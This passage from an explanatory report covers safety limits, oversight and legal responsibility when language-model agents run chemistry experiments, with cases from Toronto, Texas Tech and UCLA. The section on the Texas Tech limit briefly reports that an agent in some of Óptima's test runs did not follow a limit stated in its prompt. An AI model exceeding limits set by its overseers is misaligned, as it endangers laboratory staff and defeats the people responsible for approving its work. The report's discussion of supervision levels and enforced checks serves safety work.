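With 8 injections, random picking would succeed in all three attempts only about 2% of the time, so the agent was clearly using chemical knowledge or earlier results. But the samples are very small, and three successes in three attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Random choice is also a weak baseline, and the team did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimization or a simple fixed schedule.

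The size of the budget also changed how the agent searched. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, but in the one campaign with 28 injections it worked through the plate in order and reached it only at the 21st. The team concludes that an expert should set the budget deliberately. In a campaign that ran reactions, a generous budget might likewise lead the agent to try every permitted mixture, including those nearest the limit, whereas a tighter one would have limited it to the promising ones.

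### Operational checks and chemical checks

The team describes its checks as operational. The checks verify that a well is on the list, the method is approved and the machine is free, but they would not detect something in the well that should not be there.

That was enough for this campaign because the agent was injecting 0.2 microlitres of a diluted sample that had finished reacting. The worst likely outcomes were a spoiled measurement or a blocked instrument.

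The other option is a fixed chemical check. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes one in its design for VERID, a laboratory system that borrows from Safe-SDL. A simulation run before each experiment would include limits on container volume and a compatibility matrix, a table of which substances may come into contact, and the software would reject hazardous combinations of reagents. The matrix would have the same gaps as any pairwise table, but it would at least check the chemistry of every plan.

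### What kept the 28 wells safe

Strong oxidants are an unusual choice for demonstrating caution. USC Nanofab's *Oxidants SOP* (2023), a University of Southern California laboratory procedure, warns that mixtures of an oxidant and something combustible can react violently on mixing, after a delay, or only when heated or knocked. Half of each reaction mixture in the screen was flammable acetonitrile, and the mixtures were harmless mainly because they contained so little oxidant.

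A well at 4 equivalents held 8 micromoles of oxidant in 0.2 millilitres, or 0.04 M. Under the pessimistic assumption proposed earlier for unmeasured reactions, 500 kJ per mole, the temperature rises 278 °C for each mole per litre, so the mixture could heat itself by about 11 °C. Starting from 25 °C, it would stay far below acetonitrile's boiling point of 82 °C. Water absorbs more heat per degree than the solvent assumed in this estimate, so the real rise would be smaller.

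The possible temperature rise does not depend on the volume of the mixture. Ten litres at the same concentration could also warm by only about 11 °C, so the weak stock solutions ruled out a runaway. The small scale only limited how much a mistake could release. Temple University's *Hazardous Chemical Guideline Oxidizers* also advises leaving spare volume for foaming, and the 2-millilitre Toronto wells were nine-tenths empty.

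Whether incompatible chemicals mixed depended on the plate's layout. The people who prepared it used ten solutions, and 26 of the 45 possible pairs shared a well. The 19 that didn't include every pairing of the five oxidants. The American Chemical Society warns that permanganate reacts violently with hydrogen peroxide, and those two stocks stood on the same bench but went into different rows. Bleach and ammonium salts can give off toxic chloramines, but bleach and ammonium persulfate never shared a well.

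Nobody outside the project can tell how much of this came from the chemists' review and how much from the agent's draft. Similar review caught the DMSO in OpenAI's plan but missed the clash in Google and Molecule.one's plan, so it can't be the only safeguard.

### If the agent also prepared the reactions

The team's next step is to let the agent choose the next condition to prepare, with a human operator or approved automation making it up. The operational checks would carry over easily. The protections in the wells would not all follow:

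| Hazard | What contained it in the screen | How it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Weak stock solutions | The agent uses a stronger stock or a solid |
| Gas in a sealed well | Weak stocks and empty space | Stronger peroxide, or a fuller well |
| Oxidants meeting | The layout that people reviewed and pipetted | The agent combines two oxidants, or a robot reuses a tip |
| Late release of heat | Little oxidant, added once by hand | The agent sees no reaction and adds more |

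The best well contained the most permanganate on the plate, so an agent looking for a higher yield would naturally try 8 equivalents next. With the existing stock solution, this would still be mild, because even replacing all the water in the well with permanganate solution would give only 10 equivalents and a pessimistic self-heating estimate of 28 °C. This limit would not apply to solid permanganate added to acetonitrile.

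With hydrogen peroxide, a check on volumes could easily miss the change. The highest loading used 40 microlitres of a 0.20 M solution. If a robot drew the same volume from a bottle of 30% hydrogen peroxide, which is about 10 M, the well would hold 2 M peroxide. Breakdown into water and oxygen gives off about 98 kJ per mole of peroxide. The mixture absorbs roughly 3 kJ per litre per degree, so it would heat up by about 65 °C, to around 90 °C. The oxygen would add about 2.7 atmospheres to the sealed well, compared with 0.05 for the original stock. Peroxide usually breaks down slowly, but a trace of manganese from the permanganate row would speed up the reaction.

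The well, the volume and the injection method are the same in both cases, so both would pass every operational check. A limit on the final concentration would catch the difference, since the strong bottle delivers ten times the 0.20 M cap suggested earlier for unmeasured reactions. The software would need the concentration of each stock, and somebody would have to enter it correctly when filling the bottle.

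The bleach mixtures raise a different problem, delayed heat. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *TEMPO Plus Co-Oxidant*, a guide to alcohol oxidations, warns that all TEMPO oxidations release heat and that the release may come late. A person or an agent who sees nothing happen may add more oxidant, and then all of it reacts at once. Here too, the shield should assume that nothing has reacted until a measurement shows otherwise.

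The Toronto emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets a running injection finish. That is the right choice for a chromatograph but not for a reaction that is already heating itself. A laboratory running such reactions would also have to build and test a different stop before leaving the agent alone for another eight and a half hours.

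## Who answers for the experiment: chemical hygiene plans and responsible persons

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, safety law makes the employer responsible for deciding whether a language-model agent may run reactions overnight. The employer usually delegates this duty to a professor, a laboratory manager or a safety officer. This responsible person must assess hazardous work and approve it where the rules require. The main rules date from 1990 to 2002 and do not mention language-model agents, so applying them to an agent's plan takes some interpretation.

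### What the American laboratory standard covers

The main American rule for chemistry laboratories is 29 CFR 1910.1450, known as the laboratory standard. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* dates it to January 1990. Earlier rules suited factories that handled large amounts of a few chemicals, while laboratories use small amounts of many and often change their procedures. The standard therefore leaves most of the detail to each employer, who must set it out in a written chemical hygiene plan.

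According to the January 2025 text reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, the standard covers work that meets four conditions:

- One person can easily and safely handle the containers.
- The work involves several chemicals or procedures.
- The work is not part of a production process and does not simulate one.
- Protective equipment and practices are available and in common use.

Most agent campaigns would meet all four conditions. The third could exclude a campaign that tunes a reaction for a factory, since that might count as simulating production. The titles of OSHA's interpretation letters show that routine tests supporting production are outside the standard. For work outside the standard, the employer must instead follow OSHA's separate rules for individual substances.

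The standard also excludes work with no potential for employee exposure, such as using a pregnancy test kit. Work done by a robot in a closed cabinet probably would not qualify, because people still fill the stock bottles, clear blocked tubes and remove the waste.

The standard has a larger gap for runaway reactions. It defines a hazardous chemical as one that threatens health or can suffocate people by displacing air. Explosive, flammable and self-reactive substances are "physical hazards", which appear only in the training requirements. An employer must therefore teach staff about explosions, but the standard doesn't require anyone to calculate how hot a mixture could get or to set a limit such as T + 83c ≤ 82.

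A broader American law covers part of this gap. OSHAcademy's *The Standards*, a training page, quotes the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. After 50 years of explosion reports, an employer could hardly claim that sodium hydride in warm DMF was an unrecognized hazard. The clause probably helps less with a new mixture whose danger nobody has noticed.

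### What a chemical hygiene plan must contain

The employer must make the plan available to staff and review it at least once a year. The plan has eight required parts. The right-hand column below is an inference about how each part would apply to an agent.

| Required part | Likely consequence when an agent proposes the experiments |
|---|---|
| Standard operating procedures | Staff need written steps for loading, stopping and cleaning the robot |
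| Criteria for choosing protective measures | The plan should state which mixtures need a hood or a blast shield |
| Working fume hoods and other equipment | The robot should not start if the ventilation has failed |
| Information and training | Staff must learn about a new reagent before the agent uses it |
| Operations that need prior approval | The software needs the same list, in a form it can check |
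| Medical consultation and examinations | Records must show what was in the vial, because the doctor needs to know |
| Responsible people, including a chemical hygiene officer | Someone must be named as responsible for the agent's limits |
| Extra protection for particularly hazardous substances | The software should block these substances or restrict them to a suitable area |

The chemical hygiene officer is an employee, qualified by training or experience, who gives technical guidance on the plan. A language model cannot hold this post because it is not an employee, although an officer could use one to draft documents. In a small group, the professor may be the officer. The University of Kentucky's *Lab-Specific Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2025), a template for its laboratories, assigns the role to the principal investigator (the researcher in charge) if nobody else has it. The principal investigator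 and the officer both sign the annual review, but if they are the same person, the second signature adds no independent check.

The prior-approval requirement matters most for agents. The plan must state when an operation needs approval from "the employer or the employer's designee" before it starts, but the standard lets the employer decide which operations those are. The trade magazine Lab Manager gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. A plan for an agent could require approval for any new substance, any increase in scale and any change to the hazard limits.

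The standard doesn't define "designee", so an employer might try to give the approving role to a reviewer model. A safer reading is that a person approves the set of permitted experiments and a program enforces it. If the approval turns out to be wrong, that person can explain what they considered and why they approved the experiments.

Particularly hazardous substances include certain carcinogens, substances that harm reproduction and highly toxic ones. For these, the employer must consider a designated work area, containment such as a fume hood, safe waste removal and decontamination procedures, and include them where appropriate. An agent can make these rules apply with one substitution. If it replaces a solvent like acetonitrile in the invented reaction with DMF, which suppliers label as a danger to unborn children, a laboratory would probably have to treat DMF as a reproductive toxin.

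### New compounds and unknown by-products

The standard has separate rules for chemicals made in the laboratory. If staff know the composition of a new compound made only for the laboratory's own use, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous and, if so, train staff accordingly. If the laboratory makes a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume it is hazardous. If the laboratory makes a compound for an outside user, the employer must follow the rules on labels and safety data sheets.

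The presumption that unknown by-products are hazardous works like a shield that rejects any reaction with no heat data. ChemCrow's SafetySummary instead had GPT-4 supply information missing from the database. An employer could start from GPT-4's text, but would still have to decide whether the compound was hazardous.

An agent that makes 100 new compounds overnight could leave the employer to decide the next morning whether each one is hazardous. Staff may be exposed when they empty the plate, so it would be sensible to make at least a provisional decision before the run. A simple policy is to treat every new product as hazardous until somebody has assessed it.

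### The British and European duty to assess first

British employers have a more direct duty. Under regulation 6 of *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002* (COSHH), an employer must make a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment before carrying out work that could expose staff to a hazardous substance. According to HSE's guidance, the employer must also put the protective steps in place before the work begins. The assessment must consider the amount of each substance and the risk from exposure to several at once. COSHH covers risks to health, while separate British regulations, also from 2002, cover fires and explosions.

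The consolidated text of the European Union's Chemical Agents Directive, EUR-Lex's *Council Directive 98/24/EC* (1998), covers substances with physical or health hazards, alone or in mixtures, including substances produced unintentionally. It also covers a substance outside the official hazard classes if its properties and the way people use it create a risk. This definition fits reaction hazards well, because two fairly harmless solutions can be dangerous when mixed.

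The directive requires the employer to keep incompatible chemicals apart and to prevent hazardous quantities of unstable substances. If the work makes that impossible, the employer must avoid conditions that could set off the unstable substances. Limiting the worst-case temperature would be one way to meet that duty, although the directive doesn't prescribe a formula.

| | US laboratory standard | COSHH, regulation 6 | EU directive |
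|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and explosion | Training only | Other regulations apply | Covered |
| Before work starts | Approval, where the employer's plan requires it | Assessment made and protective steps in place | The same, for any new activity |
| After a change | Training before a new kind of exposure | Immediate review if the change is significant | Updated assessment if the change is significant |
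| Written record | The plan, plus exposure and medical records | Main findings, if there are five or more employees | The assessment, in a suitable form |

Under the directive, an employer need not apply some of the more specific measures if the quantity of a chemical means there is only a slight risk and ordinary precautions are enough. A well that can release only 15 joules might qualify, provided its contents are not very toxic. The employer would still need an assessment, and could no longer rely on the small quantity after scaling up the reaction.

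### When the next experiment counts as new work

If every new combination of temperature and concentration counted as new work, an agent would need a new assessment for every run. A 2022 University of Minnesota workshop on risk assessment, described by Stuart, found that laboratory workers wanted a method that took at most five minutes. Even at that speed, assessing 100 proposals would take more than eight hours. Some of the 38 survey respondents worked in laboratories that did not document risk assessments, so the usual human practice is not a high standard.

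None of the three sets of rules requires a separate assessment for every vial. The practical solution is probably to assess all the permitted experiments together. For the invented reaction, a chemist would assess the 102 experiments that satisfy the heat limit, including the most concentrated and the hottest, and the agent could then move among them. A change that takes the work outside that assessment would need a new one:

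| Change proposed by the agent | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.3 to 0.4 M at 40 °C | No | The assessment already covers both experiments |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 M at 25 °C | Yes | The assessment stopped at 0.5 M |
| From the original solvent to DMF | Yes | The toxicity and the possible side reactions differ |
| From 200 microlitres to 1 litre | Yes | The mixture can release 5,000 times as much heat |
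| From pellets to powder of the same reagent | Yes | The powder may react much faster |
| From a limit of 82 °C to one of 100 °C | Yes | The assessment relied on the old limit |

The table is an interpretation of the British and European requirement to review an assessment after a significant change. American employers can get the same result by listing these changes as operations that need prior approval. The software can detect most of the changes by itself, but it can't distinguish powder from pellets unless the inventory records the physical form.

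The agent may draft the assessment, but the employer remains responsible for it. Stuart's 2023 talk gives an example of an error such a draft can contain. ChatGPT told him that DMF was "highly flammable", then withdrew the claim when he asked it to name a safety data sheet that supported this. Current models would probably get this right, but asking for the source of each important claim is still a good habit. A false claim that a mixture is stable would be more dangerous than a false warning about flammability.

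A useful record would give the assessor's name, the date, and the substances, amounts and protective measures. For an agent's campaign, it should also include the version of the limits and the source of each heat of reaction. *Safe-SDL* proposes cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter, with the agent's reasoning attached to each request. Such a log would be good evidence of what the agent did, but it would not replace the assessment, because an agent can give a reason for an experiment even if nobody has considered its hazards.

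### Texas Tech: the limit that students did not know about

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student lost three fingers in an explosion at Texas Tech University that also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not issue fines, describes the case in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*. No AI was involved, but the accident is a clear example of a limit that people had stated without enforcing.

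The laboratory was making potentially explosive compounds for research on detecting them. Its two principal investigators had told some students not to make more than 100 milligrams of a compound, and expected senior students to pass this on to newer ones. None of the students the CSB interviewed said they knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", around 200 to 300 milligrams, so they were exceeding the limit well before the accident.

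The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring were making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate. They needed enough for several tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the limit. Nobody weighed the product. They did not consult the principal investigators, and no written rule at any level of the university required them to.

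The students had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed wetting would also make the larger batch safe. The senior student put about half the product in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir the mixture once more, and it detonated. An agent with a long history of uneventful small runs could make the same mistake if it had no limit on scale.

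The 100-milligram limit also left little compound for testing. The recommended samples for two of the tests were 2 and 10 milligrams, though students used closer to 20 for the second. A third test, which drops a hammer on the compound to see whether it explodes, needed 15 to 20 milligrams for each of several drops. After the first two tests, a 100-milligram batch would leave enough for only three to five drops. A formal way to request a larger amount would have brought the problem to the principal investigators, who could have insisted on several small batches.

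The university modelled its chemical hygiene plan on OSHA's standard, which concentrates on health hazards, so the plan's requirements for hazard assessment and prior approval did not cover explosions. The research contract required advance approval for work with human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for making explosive compounds. CSB (2011) adds that the same investigators' laboratories had had two similar near misses since 2007, and that the university had no formal system for communicating the limit or checking that students followed it.

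A limit written only in an agent's prompt is like the limit at Texas Tech, except that the agent receives the instruction. The agent may still not follow it, as happened in some of Óptima's test runs. A shield could prevent an agent from dispensing more than 100 milligrams, but the agent could still make 100 batches of that size and accumulate 10 grams. The limit therefore has to apply to the total amount present as well as to each batch.

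A program on the robot would not stop a student from making a large batch by hand. The laboratory could instead lock up the starting materials and issue only enough for one small batch at a time. This would prevent a large batch whether a student, an optimizer or an agent proposed it, as long as nobody saved up the material.

After the accident, Texas Tech stopped this type of work for about four months, and some partner universities stopped for up to ten. The CSB recommended that Texas Tech extend its plan to physical hazards, and closed the recommendation as acceptably completed in June 2015 (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2015). OSHA updated the standard's advisory appendix (Federal Register, 2013), but the appendix creates no new duties. As of December 2025, OSHA's list of notices on the standard shows no later change that adds a duty to assess physical hazards.

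### UCLA and the liability of a professor

In December 2008, a laboratory fire at the University of California, Los Angeles fatally injured a staff research associate. The CSB cites the case as another example of a physical hazard that deserved as much attention as a health hazard.

Los Angeles prosecutors also criminally charged the professor in charge of the laboratory and the university's governing board over the fire, under California's workplace safety law. The charges concerned safety training, protective clothing and the correction of unsafe conditions. The case against the professor ended without a trial after a 2014 agreement that included community service and a payment to a burn centre, so it produced no verdict on how far a professor's criminal liability extends.

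The charges concerned how the laboratory prepared and protected its staff. A professor who lets an agent choose the reactions still has to prepare and protect staff, which may be harder because the reactions change more often. The fact that the agent chose a reaction would probably be a poor defence if nobody had trained the staff to handle it.

The law that applied in California did not apply to Texas Tech in the same way, because federal OSHA does not cover employees of state universities and Texas had not passed a law extending the rules to them. Texas Tech followed the laboratory standard voluntarily. The standard also protects "employees", which may leave out students who are not on the payroll. A university should apply its agent rules to everyone in the laboratory, whether or not the standard covers them.

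### Remote customers and cloud laboratories

In a cloud laboratory, the person or agent that designs an experiment may be thousands of kilometres from the people who could be hurt by it. The American standard requires employers engaged in laboratory use of hazardous chemicals to protect their employees. A company that runs a cloud laboratory is therefore responsible for the safety of the technicians who load its instruments, even if a customer or a customer's agent wrote the procedure. British and European law also requires the employer to assess risks.

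The standard doesn't mention remote customers, so the rest is inference. A customer with no staff in the building is probably not the employer under it, and neither is the company that supplies the language model, unless it also runs the laboratory. A university that owns the robot and rents the model is responsible for its own staff. Contracts and negligence law may still make the customer or the model's supplier pay for an accident, and those rules differ between countries.

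The customer may know more about the reaction than the cloud laboratory does. The directive requires employers to get missing information from suppliers or other readily available sources, and the customer is an obvious source. The laboratory could require a measured heat of reaction with each order, and either refuse orders without one or run them only at very small scale. It would have to check the figure or allow a safety margin, because the customer's agent may have guessed it.

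The rule on chemicals made for outside users probably applies too. A cloud laboratory in the United States that makes a new compound and ships it to the customer would then have to classify the compound's hazards and prepare a safety data sheet, even if the customer's agent designed the molecule.

### How much supervision is enough

*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy for automated laboratories. At level 0, people do the work and the AI only advises. At level 1, a person approves each step, and at level 2, a person watches continuously. At level 3, the agent works alone within strict limits while somebody stands by. Level 4 needs only periodic oversight, and level 5, full independence, is not currently achievable. The system drops to a lower level after an incident or a broken limit, and moves back up only after people have found and fixed the cause.

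These levels describe how closely people supervise the agent, and they don't change who the employer is. Under British and European law, an employer would need the same assessment before work starts at level 4 as at level 1. The overnight part of the Toronto campaign, which ran after a researcher had approved its limits, probably resembled level 3, although it involved only measurements.

Requiring more approvals does not always improve supervision. *Safe-SDL* warns that people become less vigilant when they monitor too much information, and recommends interfaces that highlight anomalies and decisions. A person who approves 100 routine steps may miss the one that matters. It would be better for that person to spend an hour on the assessment and then see only requests that fall outside it, such as a new solvent or a larger vessel.

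Chemists who are unsure how to assess an agent's work can also ask for help. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) describes the society's Safety Advisory Panel, a group of professionals who give guidance on health and safety questions. For a laboratory giving an agent its first approved list, the university's safety office is a more immediate place to start, because it knows the building, staff and local rules.
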